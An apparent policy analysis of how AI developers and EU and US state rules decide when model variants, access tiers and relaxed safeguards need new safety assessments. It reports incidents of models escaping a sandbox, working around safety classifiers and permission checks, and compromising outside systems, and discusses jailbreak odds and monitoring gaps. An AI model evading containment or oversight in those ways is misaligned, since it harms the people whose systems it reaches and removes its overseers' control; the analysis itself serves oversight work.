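Results for Mythos usually overestimate the risk from Fable, because Fable's extra safeguards should make harmful answers rarer. But they are a poor guide to how often Fable blocks legitimate work. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, while Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards would block some harmless requests. Safeguards can also lower benchmark scores. The Decoder reported that the original Fable 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on some benchmarks because Claude Opus 4.8 had answered some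 of the questions instead.

The same weights can also have more than two sets of safeguards. Mythos 5.1 powered Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Anthropic offered the product to all its enterprise customers, but gave direct access to Mythos 5.1 only to people and organisations it had vetted. The product's narrow purpose is itself a safeguard, but no capability test can establish whether a customer could use the product to find weaknesses in somebody else's code.

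### The biology decision for Mythos 5.2

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. The finding also applies to Fable 5.2.

Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to solve a difficult problem with help from Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz quotes the main results. Across two scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

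These results suggest that Mythos 5.2 saves a lot of time but does not yet have a leading specialist's judgement. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know how high a score would have changed it. He also expected someone to eventually find a way around the models' usual failings, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

This doubt applies to both versions, but Mythos customers may be the most likely to find such a method. When experts tested Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. An approved biomedical researcher is more likely than a typical Fable user to have this skill. That does not put the model past CB-2, which concerns replacing scarce experts rather than helping people who already have the expertise. But if one of these researchers found a reliable way to correct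 the model's judgement and published it, Anthropic would have to reconsider the capability finding for Fable as well.

Anthropic's safeguards do not depend entirely on this finding. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic plans to extend its biological protections to more uses once a model reaches CB-2. It judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2 but still restricted access to some dual-use biology research, which gives some protection if the judgement was wrong.

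### Why each access tier needs its own safeguards assessment

OpenAI's framework separates evidence about capabilities from evidence about safeguards more clearly, by putting them in different reports. OpenAI could therefore reuse a Capabilities Report for a new access tier but would need to check whether the Safeguards Report still applied.

OpenAI also rejected what it called "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". A low score on such a test shows that the safeguards blocked the test's questions, but an attacker could ask different ones. OpenAI instead looks for evidence that at least one of three claims holds for each way a malicious user might cause severe harm.

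| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence OpenAI suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Malicious users can't get the dangerous help | Red-teaming, rewards for finding jailbreaks, records of past jailbreaks |
| Usage monitoring | OpenAI would stop them before they did too much harm | Tests of what monitors miss, response times, attempts to open many accounts undetected |
| Trust-based access | The people with access won't misuse the model | Gradual expansion to more users, with monitoring for abuse |

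The case for Fable rests largely on robustness, while the case for Mythos depends more on trust. Anthropic treats robustness and trust as parts of one system. Its standard protections against known biological weapons include exemptions for trusted users from its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous exchanges.

OpenAI suggests less evidence for claims about trust-based access than for the other claims, and a developer can collect that evidence only after people start using the model. The developer could learn more beforehand by asking red-teamers to apply for access under false identities or to try to take over an approved customer's account.

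Vetting also has to be better when more people apply. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 intends to cause serious harm, and vetting catches 95% of them. With 2,000 applicants, the expected number of dangerous users who get through is 0.01. With 200,000, it is one. A developer that expands a verification programme a hundredfold therefore needs to reassess it, even if neither the model nor the vetting has changed.

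Trust in a model's users is also little evidence of what the model might do by itself. OpenAI uses a separate set of claims for misaligned models, such as that the model can't act autonomously or that oversight would stop it. During outside testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but vetting the partner could not have prevented it if the model did this without being asked.

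### When safeguards change after release

The safeguards on Fable 5 changed at least twice in its first two months, although its name stayed the same. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 and soon suspended access to both. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that when the models returned, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted new US export controls "in over 99% of cases".

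A classifier that blocks 99% of attempts using one technique is not enough on its own. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If Anthropic banned the attacker after ten attempts, the chance would fall to about 10%, unless the attacker could open another account. The classifier's value therefore depends on monitoring and account security, which a test of the classifier alone would not measure.

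*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of blocked requests by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. This doesn't necessarily make the model more dangerous. If only 20 of every 1,000 blocked requests were dangerous, Anthropic could stop blocking 850 harmless ones and still block all 20. To check this, Anthropic would need to test how many dangerous requests the new safeguards miss. Repeating the capability tests would not help, because the model's knowledge had not changed.

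Changes to safeguards can also make alignment results outdated. Anthropic revised the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after changing the safeguards on helping to develop advanced AI models. Requests that trigger these safeguards now go to an Opus model. Anthropic removed a footnote about the alignment of models that had the earlier safeguards because it no longer applied.

Anthropic's policy does not clearly require a separate analysis when restrictions are relaxed. Its rule on separate analyses applies only when a model becomes more capable, and relaxing a filter does not change capability. Anthropic does promise to report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, but generally in the next Risk Report. The biology change came after the August report's coverage date, so Anthropic did not have to include it until the following report. OpenAI's rule suits this situation better because it also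 covers significant changes in how a model is deployed.

A developer can also change what each access tier allows when it releases a new version. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began allowing all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, as it already did with Claude Opus 5. It kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because that model was better at hacking than Opus 5. By the time of release, Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This was the right kind of evidence for a change in what the public could do, but its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

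### Extra training for approved users

OpenAI has used identity checks to serve security professionals with GPT-5.3-Codex. Like Anthropic's approach with Mythos, these checks change what a customer may do without changing the model. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also trained the model further for security work.

GPT-6 Cyber is therefore a derived variant as well as an access tier. Its reported parent, Astra, is already rated Critical in cybersecurity, so the variant's rating cannot rise. But a Safeguards Report based on Astra's abilities might underestimate what someone could do with a stolen GPT-6 Cyber account, and OpenAI would need new cyber tests to find out. OpenAI could more reasonably reuse Astra's biology results, since there is little reason to expect training on software vulnerabilities to teach a model about pathogens.

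Whether a version needs its own assessment also depends on the purpose of its training. OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss showed that a model can stop refusing without becoming much more capable. If a developer only makes a model more willing to help approved defenders, an earlier test of a helpful-only version may give a good estimate of what the new version can do. The developer should still repeat the refusal tests, because training a model to accept more hacking requests might also make it more willing to help with other kinds of harm.

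Trust-based access is also harder to justify for a specialised model. People want Astra for many reasons, but GPT-6 Cyber is particularly attractive to anyone who wants to break into computers. An attacker would have more reason to impersonate a security company or steal its login details, so GPT-6 Cyber might need stricter vetting than a general-purpose model.

### Versions that only staff use

Employees may use versions with even fewer restrictions than Mythos, including helpful-only models for testing. A developer can reuse its capability results for these versions if the weights are the same, but it has to assess different threats, such as a malicious employee or a misaligned model with access to the company's code.

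In its 2025 framework, OpenAI requires safeguards against biological misuse of a High model only before external deployment. For a version that stays inside the company, OpenAI relies on security controls such as limiting access to people who need it, logging that access and requiring multi-factor authentication. It may also require additional approvals. These controls help keep outsiders away from the model but do less to stop an authorised employee from misusing it. For Critical models, OpenAI wrote that its approach would have to withstand malicious insiders as well as misalignment. OpenAI now applies its public classifiers to employees' everyday use, which goes further than the 2025 rule for High models.

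Anthropic monitors how its models behave when its staff use them. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, or launched other agents with those checks switched off. Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. At a rate of 0.01%, ten million responses would include 1,000 such cases. The measured rate also leaves out any cases the monitoring missed, and Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at completing hidden tasks without detection.

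Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt much stricter controls once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. Under this recommendation, a developer should be able to show that even employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument would have to account for internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public products. Anthropic has not committed to meeting this standard itself. Its own plan is to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

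Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold, but Mowshowitz disagreed. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic had based its decision on Mythos 5.1 partly on not seeing AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. METR's central estimate is just below two, though speeding up research may not speed up progress by the same factor. Because the margin is so small, Anthropic has good reason to test its controls on staff before it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold.

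## What do European and US state laws require when a model is modified?

Developers no longer decide entirely for themselves when a modified model needs a new assessment. In the European Union, developers that follow the official code of practice must reassess a model if a change could undermine their reasons for accepting its risks. California's law is narrower because it applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027.

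### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do serious harm across the Union. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show how they meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, contains the rules on risk assessment.

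Under the chapter's glossary, one model can have many versions, with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards. A developer generally has to consider all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any in wide use. Anthropic would therefore assess Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one model. In its Model Report, the safety report a developer gives to the European AI Office, it would also have to explain how their safeguards and risks differ.

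Measure 1.2 sets out two levels of assessment. The developer runs lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, throughout a model's life, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework. A trigger point could be a date, an amount of training compute, a stage of development, or a change in user access, inference compute or tools. If these tests, a serious incident or monitoring after release raises concerns, the developer has to assess the model more closely.

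The Code requires a full assessment before a model goes on the market and whenever the developer has to update its Model Report. In a full assessment, the developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk isn't acceptable, the developer adds safeguards and starts again. The developer can reuse parts of earlier assessments "that are still appropriate" instead of repeating them.

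### When a change reopens the assessment

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, or is materially weaker. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- a condition has come about that the developer had named in advance as one that would invalidate its justification;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances (such as the tools it can use) have changed materially, for example through further post-training or more inference compute;
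- people are using the model, or building it into other systems, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one;
- better test methods or other developments suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so.

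These grounds cover several kinds of variant that company frameworks treat less clearly. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card, but under the Code a developer could not skip a reassessment merely because a pro mode has the same weights. It would have to judge whether the extra inference compute made a material difference. Relaxed filters are not among the Code's examples, but the general rule is broad enough to include them. If Anthropic had justified accepting a model's risks by citing a biology classifier, loosening that classifier could weaken the justification even though the model's capabilities had not changed.

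The rule still depends on what the developer knows. The lighter tests matter because a company that has not measured a variant may have no grounds to believe that anything has changed. Each developer must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless that model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances are unchanged, a more capable model will replace it in that group within a month, or it is "similarly safe or safer".

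### The "similarly safe or safer" test

This test lets a developer do less for a model that resembles one it has already assessed. The developer compares the new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication, or have passed a full assessment and had its report delivered to the AI Office. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this knowledge for the developer's own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

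Appendix 2.2 then sets three conditions for the new model, all of which it must meet:

1. After identifying the risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee "any materially different systemic risk scenario" compared with the reference model.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art, are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that cause no material increase in the risk.
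3. It has no known differences in characteristics such as architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or safety mitigations that could foreseeably cause "a material increase in the systemic risk". There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

When the developer applies the benchmark and characteristics conditions, it must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

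Suppose a developer has fully assessed a large model and now wants to release a smaller sibling with these scores.

| Hypothetical benchmark | Large model | Smaller sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 58% | 49% |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 44% | 40% |
| Finding software vulnerabilities | 61% | 50% |
| Attacking simulated networks | 40% | 47% |

The sibling meets the benchmark condition for biological weapons. It fails the one for cyber attacks because every relevant score has to be equal or lower, and it scores seven points higher than the large model at attacking networks. This is so even though its average across the two cyber tests is lower, at 48.5% against 50.5%. The developer would have to show that the gain in attacking networks did not materially increase the risk. The same question would have arisen for GPT-5's mini model, which outperformed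 its larger sibling on OpenAI's cyber range.

Even in biology, the sibling could fail if the developer sold it without the biology filter that protected the large model. The missing filter might raise the risk by more than the sibling's weaker capabilities reduced it.

Under Appendix 3.5, a model that meets the conditions for a given risk doesn't need independent outside evaluation of that risk before release. After release, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model, which would otherwise include the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only one. The developer also doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report, but it must still give the AI Office a report explaining how the model meets the conditions.

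The exemption from outside evaluation saves a lot of time, because the Code suggests at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most evaluations. A developer that releases models a week apart, as OpenAI has done, would have to give evaluators an early checkpoint or rely on the exemption. Appendix 3.5 has only one other exemption, for developers that cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. Those developers must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable.

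But the exemption removes outside experts when lightweight benchmarks look reassuring, and those benchmarks can miss concerns that experts would notice, as happened with ChatGPT agent. That model would probably have failed the "similarly safe or safer" test anyway, because its browser and other tools made it obviously different from o3. The risk is greater with a variant whose training changed in a way the developer does not recognise as important.

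Unlike OpenAI's framework, the Code also addresses what happens to an inherited result if the original turns out to be wrong. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped, which is a long time when people are already using the model.

### When someone else modifies the model

The AI Act's duties fall on a model's provider, usually the company that developed it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. The law firm Freshfields explains that the Commission uses this figure as a sign of a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

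For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that fine-tuned it with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would not become a provider, but one that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ would. Freshfields notes that if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold for a model with systemic risk becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that fine-tuned the same model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations could be a provider only if it didn't know the original figure and couldn't estimate it.

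Very few people who modify models will come near these figures, because fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the original training compute. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model would therefore almost never become its provider. Making thousands of hobbyists write risk reports would also be impractical. The Code instead places much of the responsibility on the original developer, whose safeguards must be robust enough for the way it distributes the model, including against fine-tuning attacks.

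The one-third rule does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that anything a provider does to a model after the large pretraining run, including fine-tuning it for a special purpose, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A provider could use as much compute for reinforcement learning as it did for pretraining, and the result would still legally be the same model.

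The provider already has duties for that model and, if it follows the Code, must reassess it after a material change, so this is less of a loophole than it sounds. The rule mainly affects whether a variant is treated as a changed version of an existing model or as a new one. A specialised version of a large model would fall under Measure 7.6 as a changed version. A smaller sibling with its own pretraining run would presumably count as a new model and need an assessment before release, unless parts of an earlier one still applied.

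The Act's duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet acted against anyone over a modified model.

### How OpenAI applies the Code

In several places, the wording of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser than the Code's.

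| | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Send an updated report on the most capable models | Decide whether to update the report on the most capable models |
| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not "materially changed" |
| Exception before a new release | A more capable model will be on the market in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month |
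| Exception for similar models | Similarly safe or safer for each identified risk | Similarly safe or safer |
| Lighter tests | Developer will run them at trigger points it has described and justified | OpenAI "may from time to time" run them |

The most important difference is in the exception for unchanged models. If OpenAI connected a model to new tools, the model's affordances would change, and the Code's exception would no longer apply. OpenAI's exception would still apply unless the tools materially changed the model's capabilities. OpenAI also promises to update a report if new uses or integrations materially increase the risk, so it might still have to act, but only after judging that the risk had materially increased.

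OpenAI gives two examples of when it would run what it calls "light touch evaluations": when it releases an updated model, and when there is reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed. The first trigger is useful because OpenAI can recognise it without predicting how capable the update will be. OpenAI would use the results to decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated report.

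The exception before a new release could often apply to a company that releases models as quickly as OpenAI does. It makes sense if the new model replaces the old one, since a new report on a model about to be withdrawn would be of little use. But OpenAI often keeps selling older models, and a report on the new model may not contain much information about them.

The published document only summarizes the framework OpenAI maintains for the Code, so the full framework may follow the Code more closely. The AI Office has access to the full framework, but outsiders have to rely on the summary.

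### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it with GPT-5.3-Codex. The act covers "frontier models", which Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes as foundation models that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A foundation model is a general model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties, including publishing a safety framework.

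As enacted, SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The law can therefore cover one model but not another built from the same base. Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations. It uses 10²⁵ more to turn the base into a chat model and, separately, 4 × 10²⁵ more to turn it into a reasoning model. The law covers the reasoning model, which totals 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, but not the chat model, which totals 8 × 10²⁵.

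Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it would rarely be covered. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the definition of a frontier developer, which requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that added 10²² operations to somebody else's model would not qualify, regardless of how much computing power the original developer had used.

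The definition does not mention distillation. If a developer trains a small model from scratch on a large model's answers, the large model's training does not seem to count towards the small one's total. The small model would then be covered only if its own training exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and distillation is largely meant to avoid training on that scale. According to the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed the bill during its passage to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold, so this result is at least consistent with their intent.

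SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a transparency report when or before they deploy a "new or substantially modified frontier model", according to the National Law Review. The law doesn't define how much change is substantial, but it requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to publish a report.

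OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't appear to define a substantial modification. The closest equivalent is its rule for updating Model Reports after a material change, which OpenAI applies to models subject to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI may use the same test in California, but this is unclear from the document.

The practical differences between the European and Californian rules depend on how a developer made the variant.

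| Variant | European rules | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuned version | Same model; new assessment if the change materially weakens the case for accepting the risk | Compute adds to the total; new report if the modification is substantial |
| Pro mode with the same weights | New assessment on the same condition | No extra training compute; new report only if the mode is a substantial modification |
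| Another company's fine-tuned version | That company becomes a provider above one-third of the original compute | Covered only if that company itself uses more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Small model with its own training run | Full assessment, with relief if "similarly safe or safer" | Covered only above 10²⁶ operations |

California's lighter approach is deliberate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, in which companies design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims. This is a reasonable way to begin when nobody knows which rules will work. But unless a company has written a clear definition of a substantial modification, a public body can't check whether the company has followed it.

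SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face breach (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A transparency report on the research model involved would not have come out anyway, because OpenAI did not plan to release the model. OpenAI had opposed the law, but by August it was asking California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November the state announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

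### New York and Illinois

Ziosi notes that California's SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027, so for now only California's can show how a state treats modified models.

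New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. This would have included an expensive small model that California's definition seems to miss, while exempting cheap experiments. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53, so the law that will apply in January may treat distilled models differently.

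Unlike the other two states' laws, Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could ask why a developer treated one update as a substantial modification and another as routine. The audit requirement might be the most useful difference between the three laws for model variants, if audits cover such decisions and not just whether the developer published its documents on time.

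### Powerful models below the compute threshold

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That figure includes post-training, according to a forum post citing a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). California also counts post-training towards the total.

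On these figures, most of the year's Claude models are not frontier models under SB 53, so the law does not require a transparency report for them. Claude Haiku 5.5 is probably among them, since it is the smallest model in its generation. Yet Anthropic treats Haiku 5.5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known biological or chemical weapons. Under SB 53, a developer less willing to publish its findings could release a comparable model without telling the public about that risk.

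The law may still cover Anthropic, because a developer needs only one model above the threshold to be a frontier developer, and "most" allows for exceptions. One commenter on the forum post thought that Mythos and Fable had probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, and perhaps Claude Opus 5.5 as well. If so, SB 53 would cover the strongest Claude models but not some of the smaller ones.

Developers may still have assessed models below California's compute threshold. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models, whatever their training compute, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds either. In Europe, the presumption of systemic risk starts at 10²⁵ operations, so the European rules would cover a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, but California's would not.

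A fixed threshold will also cover less as training becomes more efficient. The same commenter estimated that new methods had made pretraining about three times as efficient in 2026. If that is right, a developer could match a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations with about 10²⁶. To keep up, California would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and each reduction would bring in more models that pose little risk.

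The California Department of Technology has to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions each year. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires it to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that at present they often can't. The commenter had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and now thinks that several of them took less than a third of that.

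Kaplan's article is mainly about another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model has learned to predict text before post-training begins. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could better understand and monitor their models. Loss reflects gains from better algorithms, which a count of operations does not. But Kaplan points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Two variants trained from the same base model would have the same pretraining loss, even if further training had made one far better at hacking.

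## Where could a risky variant go unassessed?

The law still leaves many decisions about variants to developers, so a dangerous variant could escape assessment if a company's own rules missed it. Consider a hypothetical developer that sells a model scoring 70 on a test of hacking skill and treats a score of 90 as a warning that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The developer has fully assessed this parent model, found it below the threshold and published the results. It then makes six variants, and would learn each one's score only by running the test on it.

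The table applies version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google's framework.

| Variant and score | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Left to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled model, 66 | No new assessment without reason to suspect a significant gain | Next Risk Report, probably grouped with the parent | Optional check if the model is below the frontier | Whether anyone suspects a gain |
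| Long-reasoning setting, 84 | New assessment if it could plausibly reach the threshold | Separate analysis if "significantly more capable"; otherwise next Risk Report | Full assessment if the gain is material and undermines the case for accepting the risk | Whether 14 points is enough, and whether a setting counts as a new model |
| Coding-tuned model, 93 | Presumed below High without reason to suspect a significant gain | Same as for long reasoning | Same as for long reasoning | Whether the developer looks for the gain in the right place |
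| Fine-tunable version, 70 at release | New assessment if the existing reports no longer reasonably apply | Next Risk Report | No new capability assessment; wider access affects the judgement on mitigations | How much customers could add |
| Reduced-refusal tier for vetted users, 70 | Probably nothing, because the model is below High | Next Risk Report | No new capability assessment | Whether the vetting is good enough |
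| Staff-only successor, 95 | Covered if forecasts suggest severe risk; since November, OpenAI also reviews models before staff use | Covered only if its misalignment or automated-research risks significantly exceed earlier models' | Full assessment before any external release | The forecast, and what counts as "significantly" |

The long-reasoning setting and the coding-tuned model could each get a full assessment or none, depending on how the company interprets a few words. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy also doesn't require a Risk Report to analyse hacking, although *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists cyber operations among the threats that version 2.2 covered. Anthropic tests its models for hacking anyway, but the policy would require it only to include the coding-tuned model in a Risk Report, not to assess hacking, that model's most dangerous skill.

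### Testing only when a gain seems likely

The coding-tuned model is past the warning level, but none of the three companies' rules clearly requires the developer to run the test that would show this. Someone first has to suspect that the model has become more dangerous.

Google's check after post-training might not raise that suspicion, because it relies largely on general benchmarks. Suppose a benchmark averages scores in ten subjects, and the coding-tuned model gains 23 points in the subject closest to hacking but loses three points in each of the other nine. Its average falls by 0.4 points, so it looks slightly weaker than its parent.

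In practice, a developer that has just trained a coding model would probably think to test it for hacking, as OpenAI did with its Codex models. Automated tests are also easy to repeat. A screening test only needs to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, and OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that some evaluations can help do this even if they can't establish that a model has reached it.

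For example, the developer could run a quick version of the hacking test on every variant and fully assess any that scored 80 or more. If the quick test was never wrong by more than ten points, every variant with a true score of 90 or above would be fully assessed. If the quick scores were accurate, the distilled model and the two versions that scored 70 would need no further capability tests. The other three would get a full assessment, and only the long-reasoning setting would turn out not to have needed one.

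This defence is good if the company screens every variant, but weaker if it screens only those it already considers risky. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the highest-risk work, such as employees' use of frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning runs. It did not monitor every run that used tools, and it had underestimated the model that escaped.

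### Changes that add up or combine

A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can also miss a large gain that builds up in small steps. In the invented family, the long-reasoning setting is 14 points above the parent, and the coding-tuned model is nine points above that, or 23 above the parent.

Google avoids this mistake by comparing new versions with the last fully assessed one. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports limit how long the mistake could last. A safety margin also helps, but the parent's 20-point margin covered only one of these gains.

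A developer could make its margin more useful by deciding in advance how much change would use it up. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises that when it accepts a model's risks, it will document "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification might no longer hold. One such condition could be a total gain of ten points since the last full assessment, from any combination of training, tools and settings.

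Combinations of changes are harder to deal with because each change can look harmless by itself. Suppose a customer's fine-tuning raises the parent model's score from 70 to 78, while long reasoning raises it to 84. Used together, they might raise it to 92 if the gains add up. The combined score could be lower if both changes fix the same weakness, or higher if the fine-tuned model gains more from long reasoning than the parent does. A developer that assessed the fine-tuning service and the reasoning setting separately would not know the combined score.

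Testing every combination of features would be impractical, since even five features that users can switch on or off give 32 combinations. The best defence is to test the strongest combination first, which is roughly what OpenAI's rule on elicitation requires. If the model scores 80 with every feature switched on, the weaker combinations probably don't need their own tests. The developer would have to repeat this test whenever it added a feature, even one that another team built.

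The Hugging Face breach also involved a risky combination. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their cyber skills. The models got around their isolation controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Reducing the safeguards was reasonable for the test, but it made isolation more important. A developer therefore needs to assess the risks of its test versions before running them, even though it will never sell them.

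### Customers' and employees' versions

If a customer fine-tunes the parent model until it scores 92, the new version might go unassessed. The customer would rarely have used enough computation to have legal duties in Europe or California. The original developer may have estimated what customers could achieve, but it won't necessarily test each version they make.

Shared safeguards are the best answer to this problem. If the customer used a fine-tuning service, the developer can put the new version behind the same filters and monitors as the rest of the model family. Each version's exact score then matters less, because the filters should block dangerous requests to all of them.

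However, the parent in this example is below the threshold, so the developer may not have built strong filters yet. Shared safeguards would protect against the customer's version only if the developer introduced them before its own models needed them, which would inconvenience some legitimate security researchers. The safeguards would also have to work well, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's framework generally doesn't state how confident the company must be that its safeguards work. Shared safeguards mostly fail for open-weight models, since users can run the model without the filters.

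The developer of the staff-only successor, by contrast, can see everything the model does but may have less reason to publish an assessment. Internal models could become more important. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause protects the public from a premature release, but it may also keep Anthropic's strongest models internal for longer, and Anthropic's policy requires less public analysis of internal models.

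Anthropic has some protection against overlooking such models. Its August Risk Report describes a review process before internal deployment. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must also revisit any decision made between two Risk Reports to start using a covered model internally, and discuss whether that decision still seems reasonable. But this requirement applies only to models that Anthropic has already decided are in scope, and a successor that was exceptional only at hacking might never be included.

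### What outside assessments cover

Outside assessments have so far focused on companies and their strongest models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
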